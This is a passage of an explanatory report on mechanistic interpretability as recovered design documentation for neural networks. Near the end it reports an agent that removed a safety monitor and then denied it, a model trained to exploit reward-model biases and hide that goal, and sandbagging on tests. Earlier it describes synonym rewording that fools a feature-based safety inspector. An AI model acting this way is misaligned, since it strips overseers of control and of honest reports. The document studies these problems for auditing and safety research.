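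Gross and colleagues met this problem in the matrix that determines attention. A single pattern in it, which gives larger numbers more weight, is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The network calculates this matrix by multiplying several others. When they approximated each of those separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof worthless.

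A weak proof can still be informative, because among proofs of the same length, the proved accuracy was higher for networks that followed the single pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is, whichever method produced it.

A proof of average accuracy is a much weaker check than a search for unintended functions. An accuracy of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, and an attacker would need only a few of them for a backdoor. Running the network on every input would reveal all the wrong answers, but that is possible only because the task is so small.

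*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC is looking for mathematical explanations that fall short of proof. One possibility, which Gross and colleagues also suggest, is to estimate how errors typically combine. In the example, this would mean allowing for a total error of about 1 instead of 100. That seems reasonable for random errors, but it could miss a backdoor that someone built from many small contributions.

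### Checking features against small changes

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders only approximate a network, and researchers usually measure how closely on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tried to make them fail by replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. For a sparse autoencoder of the language model GPT-2, the average overlap was 0.37, about the score for two lists that share 11 of their 20 features. A transcoder for the same model did better, at 0.79.

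In one example, rewording a request replaced features about cultivating a pathogen with features about workplace culture. A safety inspector who relied on these features would have blocked the original request but allowed the reworded one. Some of these changes may be faithful to the model, because a synonym can change what the model does. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the synonym replacements.

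Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the difference between the model and its approximation for a region of activations around a sentence. The difference tended to grow in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to account for such regions reduced the limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 features were guaranteed to stay the same. They had to check each layer separately because verifiers can't yet track a region of inputs through the whole model.

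*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to attention, proving that a finding about one input also holds for inputs close to it. It leaves circuits that combine several attention heads for later work.

### Proving that a circuit matches a short program

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Hadad and colleagues use verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs. Their method can also guarantee that a circuit contains no unnecessary parts, but so far it works only on small models.

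In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) attempted a proof for a model the size of GPT-2. The task was to decide whether a text needs a single or double closing quotation mark. A short program can do this by finding the opening mark and copying its type.

Somani first looked for a small circuit in the trained model that did the same. In each of two rounds, the circuit was right on all 256 new prompts, but in a third, a circuit with 17 connections got one of 512 new prompts wrong. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and another on 255 of 256. The only bracket circuit Somani found that made no mistakes kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model.

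Somani then rebuilt part of the model. This meant removing its normalisation steps, which are hard to analyse, and replacing the choices made by an attention head with a short program. Somani retrained only the weights that carry that program's output. The resulting circuit has three connections, and a computer proved the following for 1,280 listed prompts:

- The circuit always chooses the same mark as the reference program.
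- Removing any one connection changes the answer for 640 of the prompts.
- Small changes to the final activations never change the answer.

The proof took 67 seconds, but it applies only to the rebuilt model. The unmodified model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right after Somani switched off the two attention heads that seemed most important, so it evidently had another route to the answer. If a design document described only the first route, an engineer who corrected a fault there might find that the other route still produced it.

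Anyone could compare the answers to the 1,280 prompts by running them all, as Somani acknowledges. The proof adds the results about the connections and the small changes. A solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, can also find disagreements that ordinary tests miss. In a separate experiment, a short program agreed with another quotation circuit on every example in a dataset. The solver then found an input on which they disagreed, an exclamation mark followed by a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The circuit chose a single quotation mark, and the program chose a double one. The program's answer looks right, so a faithful description would have to include the circuit's mistake.

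### Several descriptions can pass the same tests

A more basic objection is that other descriptions might pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search thoroughly.

A program can compute XOR in many ways, including "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". These two expressions always give the same answer, but their intermediate values can differ. When both inputs are 1, both brackets in the first expression are true, and both in the second are false.

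Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They could interpret the neurons of each part as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways, giving 45,543 descriptions in total. They then started from two candidate programs and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. Both programs reached 100% interchange accuracy, and the two together had 159 different mappings onto the network.

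As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

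These networks are tiny, and large language models might be different. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza suggests the problem can also arise when researchers study a network in great detail.

The overspeed alarm warns after two consecutive medians above 340 knots. The median of three samples is above 340 exactly when at least two of the samples are, so an engineer could also describe the alarm as counting high samples. Either description is enough to predict when the alarm will sound, for every input. But an engineer who wants to show the filtered speed on a cockpit display needs to know whether the software calculates the median. The engineer can find out by reading the code if the software is ordinary code, but in a network, a flexible enough mapping might find both a median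 and a count.

### Any algorithm can match almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem becomes extreme if researchers allow any reversible mapping. Under the following assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
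- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer by some choice of activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The activations then identify the input completely. An elaborate mapping can in effect look up the input, run the algorithm, and choose activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. A perfect score gives no information about the network in this case, because the mapping computes the answer.

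Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. Their language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm records which of the two names appears again and outputs the other. With a complex mapping, the interchange accuracy was nearly perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

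The theorem shows only that a mapping exists. Nothing guarantees that researchers can find it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, the accuracy was low.

### Restricting the mapping

Researchers could allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. Some evidence supports this restriction. While one of the language models was learning to complete the sentences, the accuracy of a linear mapping rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas a complex mapping scored almost 100% throughout. But researchers who used only simple mappings would miss anything that a network represents in a more complicated way. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, are known to represent some things this way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such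 case in a large language model.

Linear mappings can also find things that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the one" step in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. Adding 27 and 64 by hand requires carrying one to the tens, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If the model has a variable for the carry, inserting its value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could.

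They then deleted the part of the activations that this mapping used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable. The mapping had combined two unrelated patterns of activity. One differs between sums with and without a carry, and the other shifts the answer by ten. Swaps that act on both give the predicted result, although the model doesn't normally connect them. Using the same method, they made another model more likely to use a plural verb after "the woman" than after "the man", which is not a rule of English.

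Language models can compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. It shows that researchers need to check both whether changing a site controls the output and whether the network depends on that site when nobody interferes. An interchange intervention tests only the first. Causal scrubbing would probably have rejected the carry variable, because it would also have disturbed the parts that the model actually uses.

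### Preferring short descriptions that predict new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement many algorithms in a weak sense, but they don't think all of these explain its behaviour equally well. A good explanation is short and predicts what the network will do in untested situations. By this standard, the mapping that failed on new names was a poor explanation despite its high accuracy on the old ones.

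A sensible test is to check the description against kinds of input that researchers kept aside until the end. Sometimes more than one description will pass. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different description just because it has one more component than its rival. In their experiments, choosing the simplest description didn't narrow the candidates to one.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) takes an exact definition of the shortest adequate description from computational mechanics. It is the smallest set of states from which one can predict a system's future behaviour as well as from all the details. The overspeed alarm needs six states, which record whether each of the last two samples was above the limit and, if only one was, whether the last median was also above it. Any alarm that gives the same warnings has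 the same six states, whether it calculates medians or counts samples. The definition therefore picks out a unique description of the behaviour but doesn't show which of the two designs the alarm uses.

Compact proofs penalise complexity differently: a description that needs an elaborate mapping makes the proof longer, because the proof has to include the mapping's calculations. This would penalise a mapping that looks up every input. But nobody has shown that the method would always favour a single description, and it has the problem with unexplained parts described above.

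### Accepting several descriptions

Researchers can also judge descriptions by their usefulness instead of looking for a single true one. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any description that lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. Different descriptions could then coexist, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions.

Somani's proofs fit this approach well because they are exact for a stated set of inputs and do not cover others. An engineer could use one description for quotation marks and another for brackets, as long as nobody applied either outside its own set. Conventional engineers work under similar limits when they certify a component for a temperature range.

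A component's temperature is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell when a chatbot's input falls outside the set that a proof covers. Somani's solver found a counterexample just outside the 1,280 prompts. A description of a pedestrian detector with a planted backdoor could be exact for every photograph without a yellow badge and still omit the only behaviour the inspector needed to find.

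## Can a network be given a design before or during training?

Rival descriptions are a problem because researchers have to infer the design from a finished network. Developers could instead choose a design in advance and train the network to follow it, or at least train a network that is easier to describe.

### Predicting named concepts first

A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee X-ray looks for particular signs, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to work in a similar way. One part of the network, g, turns the image x into a short list of concept values, and another part, f, predicts the grade from that list alone:

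ŷ = f(g(x))

For the X-rays, the list has ten signs that radiologists use to assess the grade. For a second task, identifying 200 bird species from photographs, it has 112 attributes such as wing colour.

The list is an interface between two components, which is the kind of information an architecture document contains. A tester can compare the value for "bone spur" with a radiologist's opinion, or change the value and see how the grade changes. The interface also helps to locate faults. In one such network, the typical error in the grades was 0.44 on a four-level scale when f used the values predicted by g, but 0.16 when it used the radiologists' values, so most of the error came from reading the signs in the X-ray.

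Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

| Training method | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: train f on the true concept values | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential: train g first, then train f on its predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint: train both parts together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without named concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

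The named concepts cost no accuracy on the X-rays, but they cost between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on the birds.

### Extra information in the concept values

Joint training minimises the error in the final answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. It therefore rewards leakage, in which g passes on information that helps f but does not belong to the named concept.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether a network's concept values contain information beyond the concepts themselves by training X-ray networks with only one concept each. The joint networks' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts. A predictor given the radiologists' true value for the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, so the networks' concept values must have contained additional information.

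This is possible because the values can fall between "yes" and "no". For example, g could output 0.7 for a bone spur in a mildly affected knee and 0.9 for one in a severely affected knee. A unit test that counts anything above 0.5 as "bone spur present" would pass both.

With independent training, f doesn't receive g's predictions until training is over, so it can't learn to use such hints. The independently trained networks had errors close to those of the predictor with the true values. But independent training gave worse results on the birds than joint training, so some of the joint network's accuracy may have come from leakage.

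Leaked information can be unrelated to the concept that contains it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a person is male and stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the final answers worse. Rounding every value to "yes" or "no" reduces leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some remains. For instance, a network could give a wrong "yes" for one concept to signal something else.

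*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that developers could apply more widely. Researchers give each training image the concept labels of another image and retrain the network. If its predictions depended only on the meaning of its concepts, accuracy would fall to chance, which is 10% with ten classes, so any accuracy above that is due to leakage. One new design showed no sign of leakage, while an older one that passes on continuous values leaked strongly.

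A concept value can also be correct for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the value for "wing pattern" seemed to depend on the whole bird, although they warn that their method of finding the relevant pixels may be unreliable. This may be because Koh and colleagues labelled all birds of a species with the same attributes, so a network could recognise the species and infer the wing pattern from it. Such a network would pass a unit test on ordinary photographs but fail on a bird with wings unusual for its species.

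### Named concepts in a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of concepts that people can name, u is the contribution of a much larger set of concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The score of every possible token is exactly the sum of these three parts. The extra components make up about 4% of the model and hardly changed how quickly performance improved with more computing power.

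The model does not have to use the named concepts, because ε can carry any information the other two parts omit. The developers randomly drop parts of ε during training to reduce the model's reliance on it. They also sometimes replace the predicted concepts with the true labels to limit leakage, much as in independent training.

Their measure of success counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contributed 2 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones 7 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, although people could name the source of only 20% of the score. The split also comes after all the transformer's layers, so it describes the last step of the calculation but not how the model arrived at the concepts.

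Concept bottlenecks can add a design layer to a task that engineers couldn't fully break down, if someone can name useful intermediate concepts. Radiologists could name them for arthritis. But nobody wrote a design for recognising a bone spur, so a V-model design layer is still missing one level lower, in a smaller component.

### Training a network to follow a program

A short program can specify how a network should combine concepts, which a list of concepts doesn't. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) trains a network to match such a program. The method, called interchange intervention training, assigns each variable in the program to a site in the network. It then replaces the activations at a site with those from another input (an interchange intervention) and compares the network's output with the program's output after the corresponding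 replacement. Gradient descent reduces the difference.

One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "A and B". In the fire-extinguishing software, this could be "smoke and heat". The program has one variable for smoke and one for heat, and the developers assign a neuron to each. Before the new training, the neurons compute:

first neuron = 0.45 × smoke + 0.05 × heat

second neuron = 0.05 × smoke + 0.50 × heat

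The network answers "yes" if the total is above 1.

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Total | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and heat | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | yes | yes |
| Smoke only | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | no | no |
| Heat only | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | no | no |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Heat only, with the first neuron's value from "smoke only" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | no | yes |

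The network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly, but the last row shows that it doesn't follow the program. The first neuron should represent only smoke, yet the network's output depends on the small contribution that heat makes to it. Each neuron fails 3 of the 16 possible swaps. After one step of interchange intervention training, the network passes every swap and still answers all four inputs correctly.

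If the training loss reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the program is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. On realistic tasks, developers can test only a sample of pairs and the loss stays above zero, so they have to measure how closely the network matches the program.

### How well did the networks follow their programs?

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on images that each contain four handwritten digits. The digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, for example, the answer is the digit at the top right. The training images left out some digits in some positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right. The test images contained these missing cases.

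| Training | Correct on training images | Correct on test images | Correct after swaps, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by exchanging digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows that the result depended heavily on one design decision, which was to swap activations between positions. The swaps trained the network to treat a 3 the same way wherever it appears. Without them, the program barely helped on the test images.

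Extra images worked nearly as well here and are simpler. In another task, a language model judged how two sentences are related. Extra examples led to perfect answers but low accuracy after swaps. With interchange intervention training, accuracy was nearly 100% both with and without swaps. Correct answers alone therefore don't show that a network follows the intended design.

Following instructions in a small grid world was much harder. When the test required movement in a new direction, ordinary training produced no correct action sequences. Interchange intervention training combined with another method got 14.7% of the sequences right, and 11.8% after swaps. If the developers had delivered the program as this network's design document, the document would have been wrong about most of the swaps.

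A high score isn't conclusive either, as the supposed carry variable in Llama showed, so developers would still need a test such as causal scrubbing.

The developers also have to choose suitable sites for the program's variables. In the sentence task, results were worse when they assigned the variable to the language model's early layers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to glucose prediction for people with type 1 diabetes, notes that results can depend on the assignment.

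This method produces something close to a software architecture, with a stated job for each variable, but someone has to know that architecture already. In the digit task, the program specified how to follow the pointer but took each digit's identity from the labels, so the network still had to learn on its own how to recognise handwritten digits.

### Setting most weights to zero

Developers who don't know how to solve a task can still make the network easier to study. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this by training language models in which almost all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it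 harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

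The quotation circuit has nine connections and uses a method that a programmer might well have chosen. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. The researchers realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket over 10. The model did make mistakes on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Engineers use design documents in the same way, to find flaws before they show up in a test.

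Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with simple mappings between the two models' activations. In preliminary results, when they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred that change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to choose the other mark.

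### What followed in 2026

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the work on ordinary English. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though less clearly on one of the three tasks. But the search for small circuits could also find ones that the model didn't use. In one test, the researcher chose a rule that the model had no reason to have learned, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed the rule more than 95% of the time.

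In a more realistic test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person, here "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite gender from the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. The researcher blames the search method, not sparse training. The replication set the unused parts to zero instead of their average, which may have made the problem worse.

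*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of sparsity intended to take less compute. Most weights stay nonzero, but only a few features can reach each MLP. The researchers estimate that such a model with 1.3 billion weights takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. A sparse autoencoder may find features that the network doesn't use, but here each MLP can use only the features that reach it. Researchers still have to find out what those features mean.

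Sparse training can be used for tasks that nobody could break down by hand, because the developers don't have to specify any intermediate steps. For the same reason, it produces no design layer. The training program enforces how many weights are zero, but not what any neuron does. This is like requiring programmers to write short functions, which makes code easier to read but doesn't replace the requirements. Someone still has to work out what the neurons do after training and check that description.

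### Compiling a program into weights

At the other extreme, developers can write the whole design themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

For example, a program might calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are opening brackets. It needs two instructions:

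1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise.
2. At each token, average the marks up to that point.

An MLP can carry out the first instruction and an attention head the second. For the text "[ a [ b", the marks are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the averages are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues discovered works in much the same way, but a Tracr user would have written it down first.

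A compiled network has every design layer that its programmer chose to write, and an engineer can trace its weights back to lines of the program. If the compiler is correct, the network follows the program. But the programmer must already know how to do the task, and then ordinary code would usually be simpler. *Tracr* concludes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

The main use of compiled networks is to test interpretability tools, because researchers can compare a tool's description of the network with the program it was compiled from. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the reverse problem of recovering a program from the weights. Success on compiled networks would be only limited evidence that a tool works on trained ones, which are more complex and may be less tidy.

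In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina offer a more realistic test. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Nobody designed these neurons, but researchers know exactly what each one adds to the calculation, so a good tool should recover those contributions.

Korznikov and colleagues measured the match on a scale where 1 means that the recovered and true contributions point in the same direction. On average, a transcoder scored 0.71, the same as two directions 45 degrees apart, and a sparse autoencoder scored 0.47. Both tools had the advantage of being given the right number of neurons and how many were active, which researchers don't know for an ordinary model.

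### Letting a program take over part of a network

Developers could also train a network first and then replace some of it with readable code. This goes further than describing the network, because the code then determines what the system does. In the quotation experiment, Somani replaced the choices of an attention head with code.

AI systems can write some of this code. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single weights and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to predict where each weight matters. For instance, one weight mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

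To test a function, the researchers let it control the weight. They switched the weight on only where the function said it mattered, and this had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance. Switching it on everywhere else could restore at most 25%. A function also failed if it selected more than half of all positions in the text. They repeated the test on text that the language model had not seen:

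| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable function |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary model of general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable function. The functions also cover less than a low-level requirement would, because they predict where a weight matters but not what it should contribute there or why. Still, a reviewer who found a weight that mattered only near yellow badges would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing its purpose.

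### Replacing the whole network

Replacing a trained network completely with ordinary code would restore most of the V-model's checks. If an AI system turned a trained overspeed alarm into such code, engineers could trace each line to a requirement, measure structural coverage, and prove that the code warns above 340 knots. They could then discard the network.

As in ordinary reverse engineering, they would need to write the requirement independently of the code. Otherwise the AI system could copy a wrong limit into both the program and its specification, and the proof would still succeed.

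For a pedestrian detector, engineers still couldn't state the main property, so they could prove only simpler ones, such as that the program never crashes or reads the wrong part of memory. The program might also be as long and unreadable as the list of weights.

A shorter program would be more useful, but it might leave out rare cases that the network handles correctly. Engineers would have to compare the program with the network on a large set of photographs and decide whether the gain in clarity was worth the lost accuracy. If an AI system found a short program that recognised pedestrians as well as the network did, it would have found the decomposition that engineers could not. Engineers could then write low-level requirements for each part and would no longer need the network.

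## Would recovered design layers show what an AI system is trying to do?

A pedestrian detector only labels photographs, but a general-purpose language model can write programs, run them and send messages. The model's developers therefore want to know what it is trying to achieve as well as what it computes. A goal here means an outcome that the system represents internally and that affects which actions it chooses.

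Knowing a system's loss function isn't enough to identify the goal it learned. If human graders reward a chatbot for correct answers, it might learn to aim for correct answers or for whatever the graders like. As long as the graders make no mistakes, both goals lead to the same score.

### Behaviour specifications

The top document for a language model is a behaviour specification, a published text in which the developer describes how the model should behave. OpenAI rewrote its specification, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new text rests on five values, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Above all, the model should serve what people really intend. It should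 also avoid harm, be honest and open, support people's own choices, and act with care. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old one and finds their philosophies similar. Its main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An aviation reviewer would make the same complaint about a requirement like "warn the crew promptly".

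Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the text explains what the company intends and why. It is the final authority on how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, though some specialised models don't fully fit it. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules for action with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

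Both companies admit that their models fall short. OpenAI has tested its models against the Model Spec, which is a system test at the top of the V, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. The score depends on which cases the testers chose, so it doesn't show how often a model breaks the rules in ordinary use.

Unlike an aircraft requirement, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* names the system it describes as its primary audience, and the company uses the text to train that system. If a tester asks Claude about its values and the answer matches the constitution, this may show only that the model has learned the text.

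### What would lie between the specification and the weights?

For a chatbot, the missing documents might look like this:

| Level | Overspeed alarm | Honest chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | The warning sounds within 0.5 s | The chatbot doesn't deceive users |
| Architecture | One component reads the speed, another filters it, another decides on the alarm | One component represents what is true, another predicts what the user will conclude, another chooses the answer |
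| Low-level requirement | Warn after two consecutive medians above 340 knots | Never prefer an answer because it would give the user a false belief |

The right-hand column is invented. Nobody knows whether any commercial chatbot has components like these.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's idea of honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. What a model knows is a fact about its internal state, so a tester who sees only its answers can't fully check whether it meets this requirement.

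### Refining "do not deceive users"

Suppose again that an engineer asks a chatbot whether a bridge is safe, and that the chatbot has read the sensor records, which contain signs of a crack that no person has noticed.

A first attempt at a low-level requirement might use a number B(p) between 0 and 1 for how likely the model takes a claim p to be true:

*The chatbot asserts p only if B(p) is above 0.9.*

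To check this, researchers have to find B inside the network. The usual method is to collect statements whose truth they know, record the activations for each one, and train a simple classifier to tell the true ones from the false ones. But the classifier may find something other than truth:

| Statement | True? | Would a careful grader accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
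| Bats are blind | No | No |
| The bridge is safe | No | Yes |

Researchers can't use the first two statements to tell "true" from "what a careful grader would accept". They can use the third, but only if they know about the crack. They could construct such cases by hiding a fact from the grader, and a classifier that passed would be more convincing. But it might still have found "what the researchers would accept", and on questions that no person can answer, there are no labels to distinguish that from "true".

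The word "asserts" is also a problem, because a chatbot playing a villain in a story says many false things without deceiving anyone. The requirement therefore needs an exception for fiction, which means defining when the user knows that a sentence is fiction.

Even with a perfect B, the chatbot could mislead the engineer by saying only true things:

| Answer | Is it true? | Predicted chance that the engineer believes the bridge is safe |
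|---|---|---|
| "The records suggest a crack in the north pier" | Yes | 10% |
| "The bridge passed its inspection last year" | Yes | 90% |

This calls for a second requirement:

*The chatbot never prefers an answer because it would give the user a false belief.*

An honest chatbot may also predict what users will believe, for example to clear up a misunderstanding. The fault would lie in how it uses the prediction. If researchers had found the component that makes the prediction, they could test how the chatbot uses it with an interchange intervention, replacing the 90% with 10% and checking whether the chatbot still chose the second answer. If it switched to the first, the false belief was probably its reason for choosing the second. If it didn't switch, it may have preferred the second answer because it was shorter. Testing the answers alone could not separate these two explanations so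 directly, and this is the best argument for recovering a design.

But the chatbot might not predict users' beliefs. It might predict only how satisfied the user will be, and give reassuring answers because they satisfy users. It would then pass the second requirement and still mislead the engineer. Trying to refine the rule "do not deceive users" has at least exposed an ambiguity in it. Whoever wrote the rule now has to decide whether it covers misleading answers that neither a person nor the system chose for their misleading effect.

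Finally, the requirements apply only to the route researchers have found. Somani's language model could still choose the right quotation mark after losing the two attention heads that seemed most important. A chatbot might likewise have another route to a misleading answer, so researchers would need a third requirement, that no such route exists. This requirement is the hardest to check because they would have to account for everything in the network that can affect the answer. The refinement therefore breaks down in three places: the meaning of B, the meaning of the rule, and the completeness of the description.

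According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a safety monitor and later denied doing so. What developers need to fix depends on why the agent gave a false answer. If it still had a record of the removal when it answered, the problem is honesty. If it had lost track of its own actions, better record-keeping might be enough.

### A game with a hidden objective

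In the closest experiment to a search for a model's goal, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model an unwanted goal and asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

The model's goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It went on to exploit the few they had left out, which is good evidence that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the goal.

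Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

Three successes in three attempts are encouraging but leave the success rate uncertain. If each team independently had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time. The results were also less independent than this calculation assumes, because the teams studied the same model. It is also unclear how much interpretability contributed, since the training data contained the documents about reward models, and a team that suspected the goal could confirm it by finding them.

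Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a later, harder game in December 2025 to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Some of the models weren't sandbagging, so the investigators could also flag a model wrongly. They couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Further training on a single correct example did restore the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too.

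### Why finding a planted goal is not enough

An audit of a new commercial model starts without the assurance that there is anything to find. If the auditors find nothing, the developer wants to know how likely it is that an unwanted goal remains. Let q be the probability of such a goal before the audit, and d the probability that the audit would find it if it existed. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after a clean audit is

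q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

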